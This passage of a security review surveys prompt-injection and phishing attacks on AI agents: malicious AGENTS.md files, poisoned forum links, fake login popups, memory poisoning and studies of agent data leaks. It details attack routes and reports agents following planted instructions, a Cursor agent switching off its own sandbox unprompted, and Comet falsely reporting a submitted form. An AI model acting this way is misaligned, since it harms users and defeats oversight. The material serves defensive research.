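The download contained the genuine program and a malicious file that the program loaded when it started. That file installed remote-access software, which the attackers used to add a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's graphics card. The attackers seem to have chosen the utilities because people with powerful graphics cards use them. Microsoft warns that attackers could later use the same remote access to steal data or deploy ransomware.

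In April, Microsoft saw reports that chatbots had given users links to these domains when asked where to download software. It also found traffic data suggesting that some visits may have come from chatbots. Microsoft says only that users "may have been" directed there, and that its example of a chatbot's answer does not indicate a general fault in any one service. It does not say how many victims came through a chatbot. It also does not describe any hidden instructions to AI models, so ordinary search poisoning may have been enough to get the links into chatbots' answers.

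A much larger loss followed on 12 June 2026. A cryptocurrency user who goes by Alex reported asking ChatGPT, in Russian, where to exchange one token for another. According to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026), the answer linked to sceptre.network. This site was a fake version of Sceptre, an application at sceptre.fi for staking (locking up cryptocurrency to earn rewards). Alex connected a wallet and approved unlimited spending. Within seconds the attacker had taken about 1.9 million FXRP tokens, worth about $2.1 million.

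Public blockchain records show the withdrawal, but the claim that ChatGPT supplied the phishing link rests on Alex's account. Minfin's *Криптоинвестор потерял $2,1 млн из-за фишинговой ссылки с ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the blockchain investigator VAL tried similar questions in several languages and could not get ChatGPT to produce the link again. That does not disprove the account, since a chatbot's answers and search results change from day to day. The receiving wallet had been active since April and had collected several kinds of token, so Alex may not have been the only victim.

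Alex and the developer who lost $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT each took the harmful step themselves. An agent with access to the wallet could have signed the same approval without anyone looking at the address.

### Attacks that reached agents

Losses by agents would be hard to detect. A $3 licence looks like an ordinary purchase, and an attacker may use a stolen key weeks later, when nobody connects the theft with a page an agent read. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Criminal interest also appears to be growing. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools to target agents. Two cases from the autumn come closer to a confirmed attack than anything in the earlier scans.

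In September, the security firm Pandex examined llms.txt files, which websites use to give AI agents a short guide to their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that 8,565 of these files contained 237 references to software packages or web domains that were missing, misnamed or out of date. Anyone could claim many of the abandoned names. Pandex claimed some and published harmless code that contacted its servers when run. The first contact came after four minutes, and some of the agents that ran the code were at Fortune 500 companies.

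These agents were following the real vendor's documentation, and Pandex had written no instructions for them. A screen for injections or lookalike domains would have found nothing wrong with the vendor's page. In Pandex's tests, GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the code at least 90% of the time when given a single request to build a project from a vendor's documentation, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort. Pandex also found one abandoned name that somebody else had claimed and filled with real malware. This shows that attackers have used the method, but not that an agent installed the malware.

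The other case involved a malicious AGENTS.md, the file in a project folder where coding agents look for guidance from developers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever found the file in a customer's Downloads folder in October. The attacker had disguised it as routine engineering guidelines and written it to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack.

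Forever then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware, and Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. Codex follows instructions in such a file only in a trusted folder, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. The researchers also wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, designed to send the user's login token to a server they controlled, and it worked about half the time. The two rates are not a fair comparison of the products because the files contained instructions for different actions.

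Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised site. A website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without a click. If the researchers are right, the agent did not need to visit the attacker's page, and a screen on its searches and downloads would have had nothing to inspect. A check on the planned installation could still have caught the attack.

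## Staged attacks on commercial agents

No scan of the live web has identified an agent that gave away its user's card number or password, so researchers have staged such attacks. They set up fake shops and login pages, supply test credentials, and run commercial agents that anyone can buy or download. A success shows that the attack can work despite the maker's built-in warnings, filters and confirmation steps. Zscaler's test on 26 models could not show this because Zscaler had built the agent itself.

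One success does not show how often an attack works. A trick with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, and a security company that publishes a recording of the success may not mention the failures. The result also applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test. Makers can change a product overnight without announcing it, and researchers rarely publish a version number.

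### A forum post as a stepping stone

In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Maryland published the first clear demonstration, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They attacked Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a desktop computer, and MultiOn, which worked through a browser extension.

The researchers invented a refrigerator with AI features and gave it a website with specifications, a privacy notice and a form for card details. They had Google index the site, then wrote Reddit posts that linked to it and told the agent to finish its task there. They chose an odd product as a precaution, since hardly any real shopper would search for it. In the full attack, a user asks the agent about the product, and the agent searches Google, opens the Reddit post and follows the link to the fake site.

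In ten trials that began at the Reddit post, Computer Use disclosed the card number and address every time. When the team supplied the link to the fake site directly, the attack failed all ten times. If the two routes were equally risky, a split this extreme would occur by chance in about one in 92,000 experiments.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the trust that agents place in established platforms. Linking through a Reddit post helps the attacker in other ways. A check of the first address shows only Reddit. Moderators have less reason to remove the post because it doesn't ask for card details, and the attacker can keep the harmful text on a site that no moderator controls.

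The post contained an instruction as well as a link, and the agent may have followed the instruction regardless of where it appeared. Reddit's reputation may therefore not fully explain why the attack worked. The team varied the wording, the images and the name of the Reddit community, and found that plain text with little justification worked best. They do not report testing the same post on an unknown site, which would have separated the two explanations.

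A screen that checks each page separately would assess a forum post with a link, then a shop with a form. The sequence is more suspicious than either page because the user never named this shop, an anonymous post is the only source for it, and the shop asks for a card number in return for product information. Li and colleagues describe a related problem for screens that check only the agent's output, since sending a card number is correct at a shop the user has chosen but harmful at a scammer's.

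The same route led Computer Use to download and run a program from a site that the researchers had deliberately made look suspicious. It also led the agent to email the user's parent from the user's own account, asking for money or card details. Each attack worked in all ten of its trials. For the email test, the researchers put the account's login details in the agent's standing instructions because Computer Use could not start with the mailbox already open.

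All these rates are for Computer Use, since MultiOn went offline before the team began counting. With ten successes in ten trials, the true rate for that exact set-up could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. The rates also exclude the chance that an agent finds the post. The team measured retrieval for PaperQA, a research agent that searches a collection of documents. They planted one document among more than 10,000 and described its method as the most efficient. PaperQA retrieved it in all 100 trials when asked for the best method. An attacker on the open web would face far more competition.

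Anthropic launched Computer Use with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it has since replaced several times. The numbers therefore come from an older model, but the attack route does not depend on any one model.

### Comet and the scam pages

Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested Perplexity's AI browser Comet in August 2025. Some of its tests used scams designed for people. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a fake Walmart shop that the researchers made with a single prompt to a website-building tool. They opened the shop in Comet and told the browser to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. In others, it treated the site as suspicious and refused, or asked the user to complete the checkout.

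Guardio gives no counts. According to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, when journalists tried ordinary purchases, Comet filled a shopping cart but would not enter payment details. This differs from Guardio's result, but both accounts can be true because Comet did not behave the same way every time.

In another of the August tests, a page showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Hidden text that only the agent could read supplied the pretext that an AI was allowed to solve this one. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. The Hacker News (2025) calls this technique, PromptFix, a prompt injection. Guardio stresses that the text offers the agent a way to finish its task and does not try to override its orders.

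In March 2026, Guardio used Comet's own warnings to improve a scam. *AgenticBlabbering* explains how the company's researchers intercepted the traffic between Comet on their computer and Perplexity's servers. The traffic included screenshots, planned actions and the agent's reasons for finding a page suspicious. An attacker can collect the same information by running Comet on their own computer.

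The researchers built a program that read Comet's objections, rewrote the scam page to address them and tried again. In their scenario, a user has received a message about an unwanted account at a pet shop and asks Comet to log in and submit a refund form. Comet gave a strong warning about the first page, which was deliberately crude, and a milder one about the second. On the third, it read the page's text as well as the screenshot and objected to pressure tactics that often work on people. On the fourth, it entered the credentials and reported that it had submitted a refund form, although no form existed. The process took less than four minutes.

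Guardio describes an attack in which an AI agent edited a web page until Comet accepted it, while Comet itself stayed the same. The Hacker News (2026) instead reports that the researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The method Guardio describes is simpler and more worrying, because it requires no expertise in training models.

Guardio argues that a page tuned against one agent will work on everyone who uses that agent, whereas an ordinary scammer has to fool many different people. This is plausible, but Guardio did not test it. Its post describes a single run and does not report whether the final page worked a second time, on another account or with a differently worded request. Comet behaved inconsistently in the fake shop, which is a reason to expect some failures.

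The company advises agent makers to have an agent stop without explaining why. This would slow such an attack but not prevent it, because the attacker would still see whether the agent went ahead and could keep trying variations. Honest users would also not learn why the agent refused.

### A puzzle that leads into a logged-in account

In both Guardio scenarios, the user had asked for a purchase or a login, so the agent had some reason to enter private data. LayerX, another browser-security company, got agents to hand over credentials during a game. Its post covers six products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the findings on 24 June.

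The user opens a page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to win it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the agent soon starts giving them. A later step requires the agent to visit another address on the puzzle's site and copy the text there. That address redirects to a GitHub repository that the user can open because they are logged in. In the test, the repository held a plain text file with SSH credentials, which give access to remote computers. All six agents copied the credentials and gave them to the puzzle page.

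LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after a video game about a brainwashed character. It concludes that the agents stopped applying real-world safety rules because they believed they were in a game. But its post describes no control test, such as the same page with correct sums. The agent might have copied the file without any false arithmetic, because the user had told it to win and winning meant following the page's steps. Screening for claims that normal rules don't apply would help only if the attack needs such claims.

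The redirect is a more dependable warning sign. An address check made before the agent follows the link covers only the puzzle's own domain, so the screen has to check again where the browser ends up. It can also examine the last action, when the agent is about to enter text from a private repository into a form on an unrelated site. LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading anything in a logged-in account. This would also interrupt some legitimate tasks, but a puzzle should rarely need access to an employer's code.

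The post does not give the number of attempts per product, so "all six" means that each agent failed at least once. In an earlier test by the same company, Perlov and Warburg (September 2025) opened 100 recently reported phishing pages in five browsers (*LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable*). Microsoft Edge stopped 54, Chrome 47, Dia 46, and Comet and Genspark 7 each.

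The 85% in that title describes the wrong quantity. Comet stopped 85% fewer pages than Chrome, but it let through 75% more (93 compared with 53). The test measured only whether the browser blocked each page, and an agent might still have refused to enter anything on a page that loaded. Perlov and Warburg credit an add-on from their company, LayerX, with 98% in a test the company designed. Akamai, a larger internet company, has since bought LayerX.

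### Browsers inside coding tools

Coding assistants now include built-in browsers so the agent can preview a website while building it. Forever Security, which found the malicious AGENTS.md file in October, also attacked five of these products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes the results.

The attack on Cursor used social engineering. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked permission to run the command, which the developer could approve with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what a command can do, then blocked it. The agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack did not work every time, and the test command only opened the calculator, but a real attacker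 could have run any program with the developer's privileges.

This case weakens the argument for confirmation prompts, because the developer approved the action. A prompt protects the user only if it makes clear what the command will do and where it came from.

The flaws in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop were closer to ordinary software bugs. A developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a financial report, then clicks a link the assistant offers to a page in the project's folder. Code in that page could read files elsewhere on the disk. On the researchers' machine, it collected SSH keys and access tokens and sent them out. There is little for the model to detect, since opening a project's own page is a normal step. A screening model would need to examine the page's code or the outgoing connection.

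In GitHub Copilot, a web page could set the address that the browser displayed, and the researchers made their page show GitHub's login address. A screening tool that relied on the displayed address would have approved their page.

### A phishing message in the assistant's own answer

An attacker can also use the assistant to phish its own user. *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026 by the identity security vendor Permiso, tested Firefox's option to have ChatGPT summarise the current page. The researchers added instructions to the front page of a GitHub project. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to the researchers' site. The same attack worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted.

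ChatGPT displayed the link as a clickable link in its answer, with no sign that it came from the page. It displayed images the same way, so the researchers could also insert a QR code. A user who scans the code opens the address on a phone, where the desktop browser's warnings and the password manager's domain check do not apply. Loading an image also gives the attacker the reader's IP address, browser type and time of reading. The researchers did not show that an image could send the content of a conversation to the attacker.

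eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself. The agent needs no password or payment tool and takes no action on any account, so a screen that checks only tool calls would miss it. Someone has to check the answer before the user sees it, for example by labelling every link that came from the page and refusing to load the page's images. Permiso did not test the attack on members of the public, so nobody knows how many would click.

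There is some outside support for the result. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication.

### False contacts in long-term memory

Permiso's message disappears when the user closes the conversation, but an attacker who can write to an agent's long-term memory could influence tasks weeks later. Faizan describes a hypothetical case in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. An attacker publishes a page designed to rank for searches about emergency travel bookings. Hidden text near the bottom names a fake company as the official provider for urgent changes and asks the agent to remember it. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the agent recommends the fake company.

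By then, a screen on web pages would miss the false contact, because the agent gets it from its own notes. The user may also be unable to find it. Li and colleagues had already warned that users could not see what MultiOn kept in its long-term memory, which could include card details from an earlier purchase.

Forcepoint, where Faizan works, advertises the attack under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory", but Faizan describes the example in a note as "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The accompanying program contains no language model. It searches the page for fixed phrases, saves what follows them and later repeats it to the user. The attack worked because the program's author wrote it to do this, so the result provides no evidence about any real assistant.

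Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* discusses MemoryTrap, a method for compromising Claude Code's memory. Its discoverers say the problem has since been fixed. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a growing number of attempts to plant promotional claims in assistants' memories, and warned about "Summarize with AI" buttons that do this when clicked. The companies behind these attempts wanted assistants to recommend them, but a scammer could use the same method to plant a false support contact.

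Faizan also proposes a screen for new memories. It would record where each memory came from and whether the user had confirmed it, and would hold any memory that contradicts an existing one, such as a second "official" travel provider. These checks are sensible, but the scoring in the sample program is much too crude for real use. It adds 25 points if the user has not confirmed the memory and another 25 if it contains a word such as "support", "contact" or "booking", then rejects anything with 50 points or more. It would therefore reject an unconfirmed but true note that a hotel's booking desk closes at six.

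### Makers' responses

Neither Li and colleagues nor Guardio record a response from the makers of the agents they attacked. The other researchers do:

| Product | Researchers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | LayerX | Fixed after a report in October 2025 |
| Comet | LayerX | "Closed / ignored" after a report in October 2025 |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | LayerX | No response to reports in October 2025 |
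| Claude extension for Chrome | LayerX | "Patch failed" after a report in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT page summaries | Permiso | OpenAI could not reproduce the first report and marked the second as a duplicate |
| Cursor | Forever Security | Fixed on 1 October 2026, three weeks after the report, without a reply |
| GitHub Copilot | Forever Security | Fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Forever Security | Anthropic declined the report, but accepted one from another company filed a day later |
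| VS Code | Forever Security | Microsoft declined the report |
| Codex | Forever Security | No reply from OpenAI to a report in July 2026 |

LayerX first reported its attack about eight months before the news coverage in June. OpenAI had fixed Atlas by the time of that coverage, so the finding that all six products had failed was out of date for at least one of them. Anthropic also patched Claude, but the patch failed, and LayerX does not explain what Anthropic changed or how the attack still worked. OpenAI classified Permiso's second report as a duplicate, which suggests that someone else had already reported the problem.

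By 29 October, Codex and VS Code still had no fix for the file-reading flaw. Anthropic and Microsoft had both declined Forever's reports, pointing to the prompt where developers choose whether to trust a project's folder. On this view, a developer who trusts a malicious project has accepted the risk. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it and the prompt gives "zero protection to the user". Forever does not expect a patch for the Downloads-folder attack either. According to TechRadar, its researchers consider an agent that follows a planted instruction file to be working as designed, and advise users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder.

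## Experiments with fake login pages and persuasive requests

Demonstrations against commercial products rarely measure how often an attack works, and they seldom show which part of a trick worked. Two studies from 2026 addressed both problems by attacking open-source agents on pages that the researchers had built or copied. One study varied the pretext and the request separately across 500 tasks, and the other used a single pretext, a false claim that the agent needed to sign in, across 1,175 tasks. In both studies, agents did what the attacker wanted in most runs. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

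### Two measures of a deceptive page

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called AgentBait. In each test, the user supplies a goal and some background facts, while the attacker supplies a pretext and an action for the agent to perform. Environment consistency (α) measures whether the page's claims fit what the agent already knows, and intention consistency (γ) measures whether the requested action fits the user's goal.

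| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | The pretext contradicts what the agent knows | The agent knows a bank's domain, and a message from a misspelled version of it requests account validation |
| α = 1 | Nothing the agent knows contradicts the pretext, which may still be false | A message from a colleague's known address requests help with identity verification |
| γ = −1 | The act conflicts with the goal | The user wants to read product reviews without disclosing personal data, and the page requests a home address |
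| γ = 0 | The act seems consistent with the goal but goes beyond it | The user wants to register for a website, and the form requests a bank card number |
| γ = +1 | The act is part of the goal | The user is applying for a job that requires personal details, and the form requests a national ID number |

Wu and colleagues count five of the six combinations as attacks. They leave out α = 1 with γ = +1 because the user wants the act and nothing contradicts the page. But this excludes a common kind of phishing. For example, a user might ask an agent to log in to an unfamiliar shop, and the agent might reach a good copy of the site. The user wants the agent to log in, and the agent doesn't know the real address, so it has no fact that contradicts the page.

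The researchers paired five pretexts with four things an attacker might want: a permission such as camera access, the download of an untrusted file, personal details such as a phone number, or sensitive data such as a card or ID number. They placed each of the 20 pairs in five situations (online shopping, a job application, travel planning, a survey and an email reply) and tested each version under the five combinations of α and γ, for a total of 500 tasks. When the attacker wanted data, the agent's prompt contained that data.

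The tasks ran on five open-source frameworks that connect a model to a browser: Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, SeeAct and LiteWebAgent. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attack counted as successful if the agent's action log showed the harmful act, such as typing the supplied card number into a field.

### What the agents agreed to do

The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average. The success rate was highest against LiteWebAgent (72.0%), although its standing instructions required the model to stay strictly within the task. It was lowest against Skyvern-AI (62.6%), which had no such safety wording. The frameworks differ in many other ways, but these results give no sign that such instructions helped.

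The average success rates for the five combinations show how much the user's goal mattered:

| | Act conflicts with the goal (γ = −1) | Act seems consistent (γ = 0) | Act is part of the goal (γ = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext contradicts what the agent knows (α = 0) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Nothing contradicts the pretext (α = 1) | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not counted as an attack |

Attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points more often when the requested act seemed consistent with the goal than when it seemed to conflict. A fact that contradicted the page lowered success by only two or three points. Each figure comes from about 500 runs, so that difference could be chance. The agents therefore made little use of what they knew. In Zscaler's DeBank test, a reference to the genuine site protected every model, but Zscaler had asked the models directly which sites were trustworthy. The agents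 in AgentBait had to think of checking the page against what they knew.

Agents performed the act more than half the time even when it conflicted with the user's goal. Some of these users had explicitly forbidden it, for example by telling the agent not to disclose sensitive information.

Agents most often complied with requests to grant permissions, doing so in 80.9% of the relevant runs. They disclosed personal details in 72.0%, downloaded files in 69.9% and gave up sensitive data in 56.4%. (These figures average about 70%, not 67.5%. The paper does not explain the difference, which is small compared with the gaps between categories.) GPT-4o seems to have learned to protect card numbers better than to question a camera request or a download.

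Agents explicitly refused in only about a quarter of all runs, and these refusals account for 597 of the 824 failed attacks. The other attacks failed because the agent made a mistake, such as repeating a useless action until time ran out, clicking on something that did not respond, or choosing the wrong part of the page.

Agents' technical errors also explain most of the results on more realistic pages. Wu and colleagues copied pages from 26 real websites and added a popup that appeared as the agent was completing its original task. Combining the two strongest pretexts with the two strongest objectives gave 104 test pages. Attack success fell by 12.4% compared with the simplified pages. Agent-E sometimes navigated to another site, SeeAct confused elements on the page, and LiteWebAgent crashed on characters such as the pound sign. Agents complied in more than 70% of the runs in which they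 either complied or refused. A more capable agent would avoid the crashes and wrong clicks, which could make it easier to exploit.

### Task fit and pressure

The most effective pretext on average was an extra step in the user's own task. A false claim of urgency, common in phishing aimed at people, was the least effective.

| Pretext | Average success | Lowest framework | Highest framework |
|---|---|---|---|
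| An added step in the task | 76.0% | 73% (Browser Use) | 79% (LiteWebAgent) |
| A trusted identity, such as a bank or colleague | 75.8% | 68% (SeeAct) | 85% (Agent-E) |
| A reward | 69.8% | 54% (Browser Use) | 78% (Skyvern-AI) |
| A claim that most other users have complied | 65.2% | 60% (Browser Use) | 73% (LiteWebAgent) |
| Urgency | 62.6% | 43% (Skyvern-AI) | 83% (Browser Use) |

The average for urgency combines very different results across frameworks. Urgency was the most effective pretext against Browser Use and the least effective against three of the other four, even though all five ran the same model. An added step worked about equally well against all five, so it would suit an attacker who does not know which agent will visit.

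Wu and colleagues tested the wording of such a step on a course registration form. They put the attacker's request to the agent at the end of the form and changed only the sentence that introduced it.

| Introduction to the request | Average success |
|---|---|
| Needed to complete registration for the user's course | 78.4% |
| Optional, so the user may skip it | 65.0% |
| None | 55.0% |
| Needed to complete registration for a different course | 48.4% |

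Naming the right course raised success by 23 percentage points compared with no introduction. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 12 runs per framework in each condition, or 60 in total. With that many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point increase, but it could explain the smaller differences from the control.

In the control condition, with no persuasion on the page, agents still did what the attacker wanted 55% of the time. If other tasks work the same way, much of AgentBait's headline success rate came from agents completing whatever a form contained, and the pretexts only added to it.

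Position had a smaller effect. Malicious fields at the end of a form succeeded 8 percentage points more often than fields at the start, perhaps because agents treated the last field as the natural last step. Popups succeeded in 54.4% of runs when they appeared as the page loaded and in 36.0% when they followed a click, but most of that gap comes from Skyvern-AI, against which the success rate dropped from 72% to 8%.

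The researchers removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from those pages to test the appeal of a trusted identity. Average attack success fell by 14.3%, and by 30.8% on Agent-E. In one task, Agent-E had written in its log that disclosing personal information complied with government regulations. After the researchers removed the word "government", it wrote that personal information should not be disclosed.

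Results from late 2026 support the finding on task fit but not the one on authority. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents that manage email. Six agents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, safely handled every phishing message from older public collections. The researchers then used each agent's responses to improve the messages. In 180 tests of the improved messages, agents failed to treat the email as phishing 51 times and complied with the request 21 times.

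Messages that presented the request as a continuation of existing work were more likely to get past the agents. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Urgency and authority had negative correlations with success (−0.20 and −0.15), so both seemed to make the agents more cautious. These correlations are weak, and they could also reflect differences between the agents, because each agent received messages tuned to it.

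A direct test gave a clearer result. Tan and colleagues rewrote one set of instructions for generating emails and compared how often two agents handled the messages safely:

| How the emails presented the request | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly as a continuation of existing work | 25% | 67% |
| Without that framing | 58% | 92% |
| With authority and urgency in its place | 100% | 100% |

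The percentages are consistent with only 12 phishing emails per condition, but GPT-5.4's rise from 25% to 100% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A filter that looks for urgent or official-sounding language would have missed the emails that worked best. OpenAI's 2025 example, which read like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, used the same approach.

The two studies' results on authority may differ because they tested different models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have had time to train newer models on fake official notices. AgentBait's authority category also included messages from colleagues, which can look like ordinary work. Neither study tested an old and a new model on the same messages, so the cause is uncertain.

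### A false need to sign in

LoginTrap, the August 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, is a version of the added step in which the attacker does not know what the user has asked for, which model or framework the agent uses, or what safety instructions it has. The attacker controls only a copied page with a login popup and the form behind it. The popup has a close button, so the agent can dismiss it and continue.

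The researchers copied 80 pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information sites. They took 1,175 matching tasks from Mind2Web, a public collection of realistic web tasks such as finding or comparing information. Software wrote each popup to suit its page and rewrote those that failed in trials.

The main test ran Browser Use with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of runs and entered private data on the next page in 86%, so an agent that clicked the button nearly always entered data too.

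The models differed mainly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 filled in the form most consistently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues attribute this to interruptions, not to suspicion of the login, and conclude that an agent that is better at finishing tasks can leak more information. This agrees with AgentBait's results on copied websites, where some attacks failed because the agent was clumsy rather than cautious.

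Every page produced at least one leak within nine attempts with all four models. This adds little to the 86% average, because even a page that worked only 30% of the time would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in nine independent attempts.

Guo and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in three frameworks. Agents clicked the login button in 84% to 94% of runs and entered data in 68% to 89%, averaging 79%. LiteWebAgent, which describes an action first and then matches it to something on the page, had a lower rate. The extra step may have caused more failed clicks and incomplete forms. Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking progress, which may have helped it finish the attacker's form. In AgentBait, LiteWebAgent was the most vulnerable framework and Skyvern-AI the least, so neither study supports choosing a framework for its resistance to deception.

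The researchers tried adding defences to the user's instructions and the agent's standing instructions, and checking the agent's actions. These defences reduced leakage, but agents still disclosed private data.

### Sign-in as a security boundary

Guo and colleagues recommend treating sign-in as a security boundary, where the agent needs a separate reason to continue. Before the agent signs in, a screen would check whether the user's task requires a login and the data the form requests. This check is narrower than judging whether the page looks suspicious. An agent comparing hotel prices on a public page usually doesn't need the user's password, however convincing the popup is.

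An agent can't judge every login request only by whether the task needs it. Guo and colleagues cite a survey that found login pages on about 359,000 of the million most visited sites, and some genuine sites hide a price or an article until the visitor signs in. Blocking every login the user didn't mention would interrupt legitimate tasks. The agent could instead close the popup, try another source or ask the user.

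The check also fails when the user has asked for a login, because the task then requires one. Whether the site should receive the credentials depends on its address, so a screen needs to check both whether the task requires a login and where the credentials would go. Wu and colleagues' defence, SUPERVISOR, similarly checks both γ and α before the agent acts.

### Conditions that differ from normal use

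Neither study tested whether agents can spot a false address. The researchers hosted all the pages locally, so the agents had no realistic lookalike domain to notice and no blocklist or browser warning to help them. Some real phishing pages would therefore have been easier to stop, but a cautious agent might have found it odd that a travel company's page came from a local server.

The agent received invented private data along with the task. In AgentBait, a prompt could contain an ID number followed by a request to buy a computer. An agent might reasonably infer that the user had supplied the number for it to use. Many people keep their passwords in a password manager, which normally fills them in only on the domain where the user saved them. The success rates therefore measure how often a model gives away data it already has, and an agent that has to request each password might leak less.

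LoginTrap also limited each run to five steps. An agent that clicked the login button late could run out of steps before completing the form, so the limit may have lowered the attack's success rate. It also left agents few steps to finish the original task, check the site elsewhere or ask the user a question.

### Tests on newer models

The closest tests on models from late 2026 use different attacks, so they are not replications. They suggest that newer models are more protective of passwords on sites that look fraudulent, but can still sign in to a fake site when the user asks.

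In *ScamWorld* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. The share of sites on which the agent took the harmful final step ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 18%.

Agents went ahead in 28% of cases involving a payment, but only 2% of those involving credentials, card details or wallet access. When the user's instructions contained a password, a code or a recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it, whereas the rate in LoginTrap was 86%.

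The test pages explain part of the contrast. *ScamWorld* made sure that a sign of fraud appeared before the final step, which meant adding one to about half the sites. LoginTrap's pages were copies of ordinary sites with one extra popup. The user's request still strongly influenced agents in *ScamWorld*. Agents expressed concern in 354 of the runs in which they were deceived, and in 317 of those they cited the request as their reason for continuing.

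A one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams reduced deception by 24 points across three of the models and task completion on genuine sites by 3 points. General safety wording had shown no clear benefit in AgentBait, but the newer models seem to benefit more from it.

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found less progress. They gave four leading agents a wallet, a social security number and a password, and sent them to 91 scam sites built for the test. The sites were highly effective at extracting this data, and the researchers report that the weakness persisted despite several kinds of mitigation.

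*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) includes the address that the earlier studies lacked. It has 15 invented services, each with an official domain, and fake login pages with faults such as a misspelled domain or the right name with the wrong ending. In one test, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In another, the user asked it only to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email.

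| Model | Leaks when asked to sign in, with no guidance | Leaks when asked to sign in and compare the address with the official domain | Leaks when asked only to sort an inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |

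The inbox figures average over several kinds of safety guidance. The rates without guidance are a harsh measure of the models, because the services are invented and an agent cannot already know their official domains. AgentBait leaves out a similar case, in which the user wants to log in and the agent has no known address to check against. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the agents the official domain and told them to check against it, leaks fell sharply for all five models.

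Most of the two Claude models' remaining leaks may not have involved phishing in the usual sense. One of the eight faults was an unencrypted login page on the official domain, which an attacker can exploit only by intercepting the connection. These pages made up 12.5% of the phishing cases, almost exactly the Claude models' remaining leak rate, so the two models may have failed on little else. Another fault, a certificate warning before a login page on the official domain, made up a further 12.5%. These two faults alone could account for the other three models' remaining leak rates of between 20% and 25%, so the rates are not evidence that any of the models missed a false address.

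Supplying the domain also made agents more willing to use genuine pages. Opus 4.8 failed to sign in to 18.8% of genuine pages without this guidance and to none with it. Cautious requests from users led to more failed sign-ins on genuine pages. When users asked the agent to check the site first, Sonnet 5 leaked in only 7.8% of phishing cases but failed to sign in to 51.6% of genuine pages.

Six of the seven models tested leaked less often when the user expressed urgency, for example by saying that an account was about to lock, than when the request was neutral. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Because the urgency came from the user and not the attacker, this finding is only indirectly relevant to AgentBait's results.

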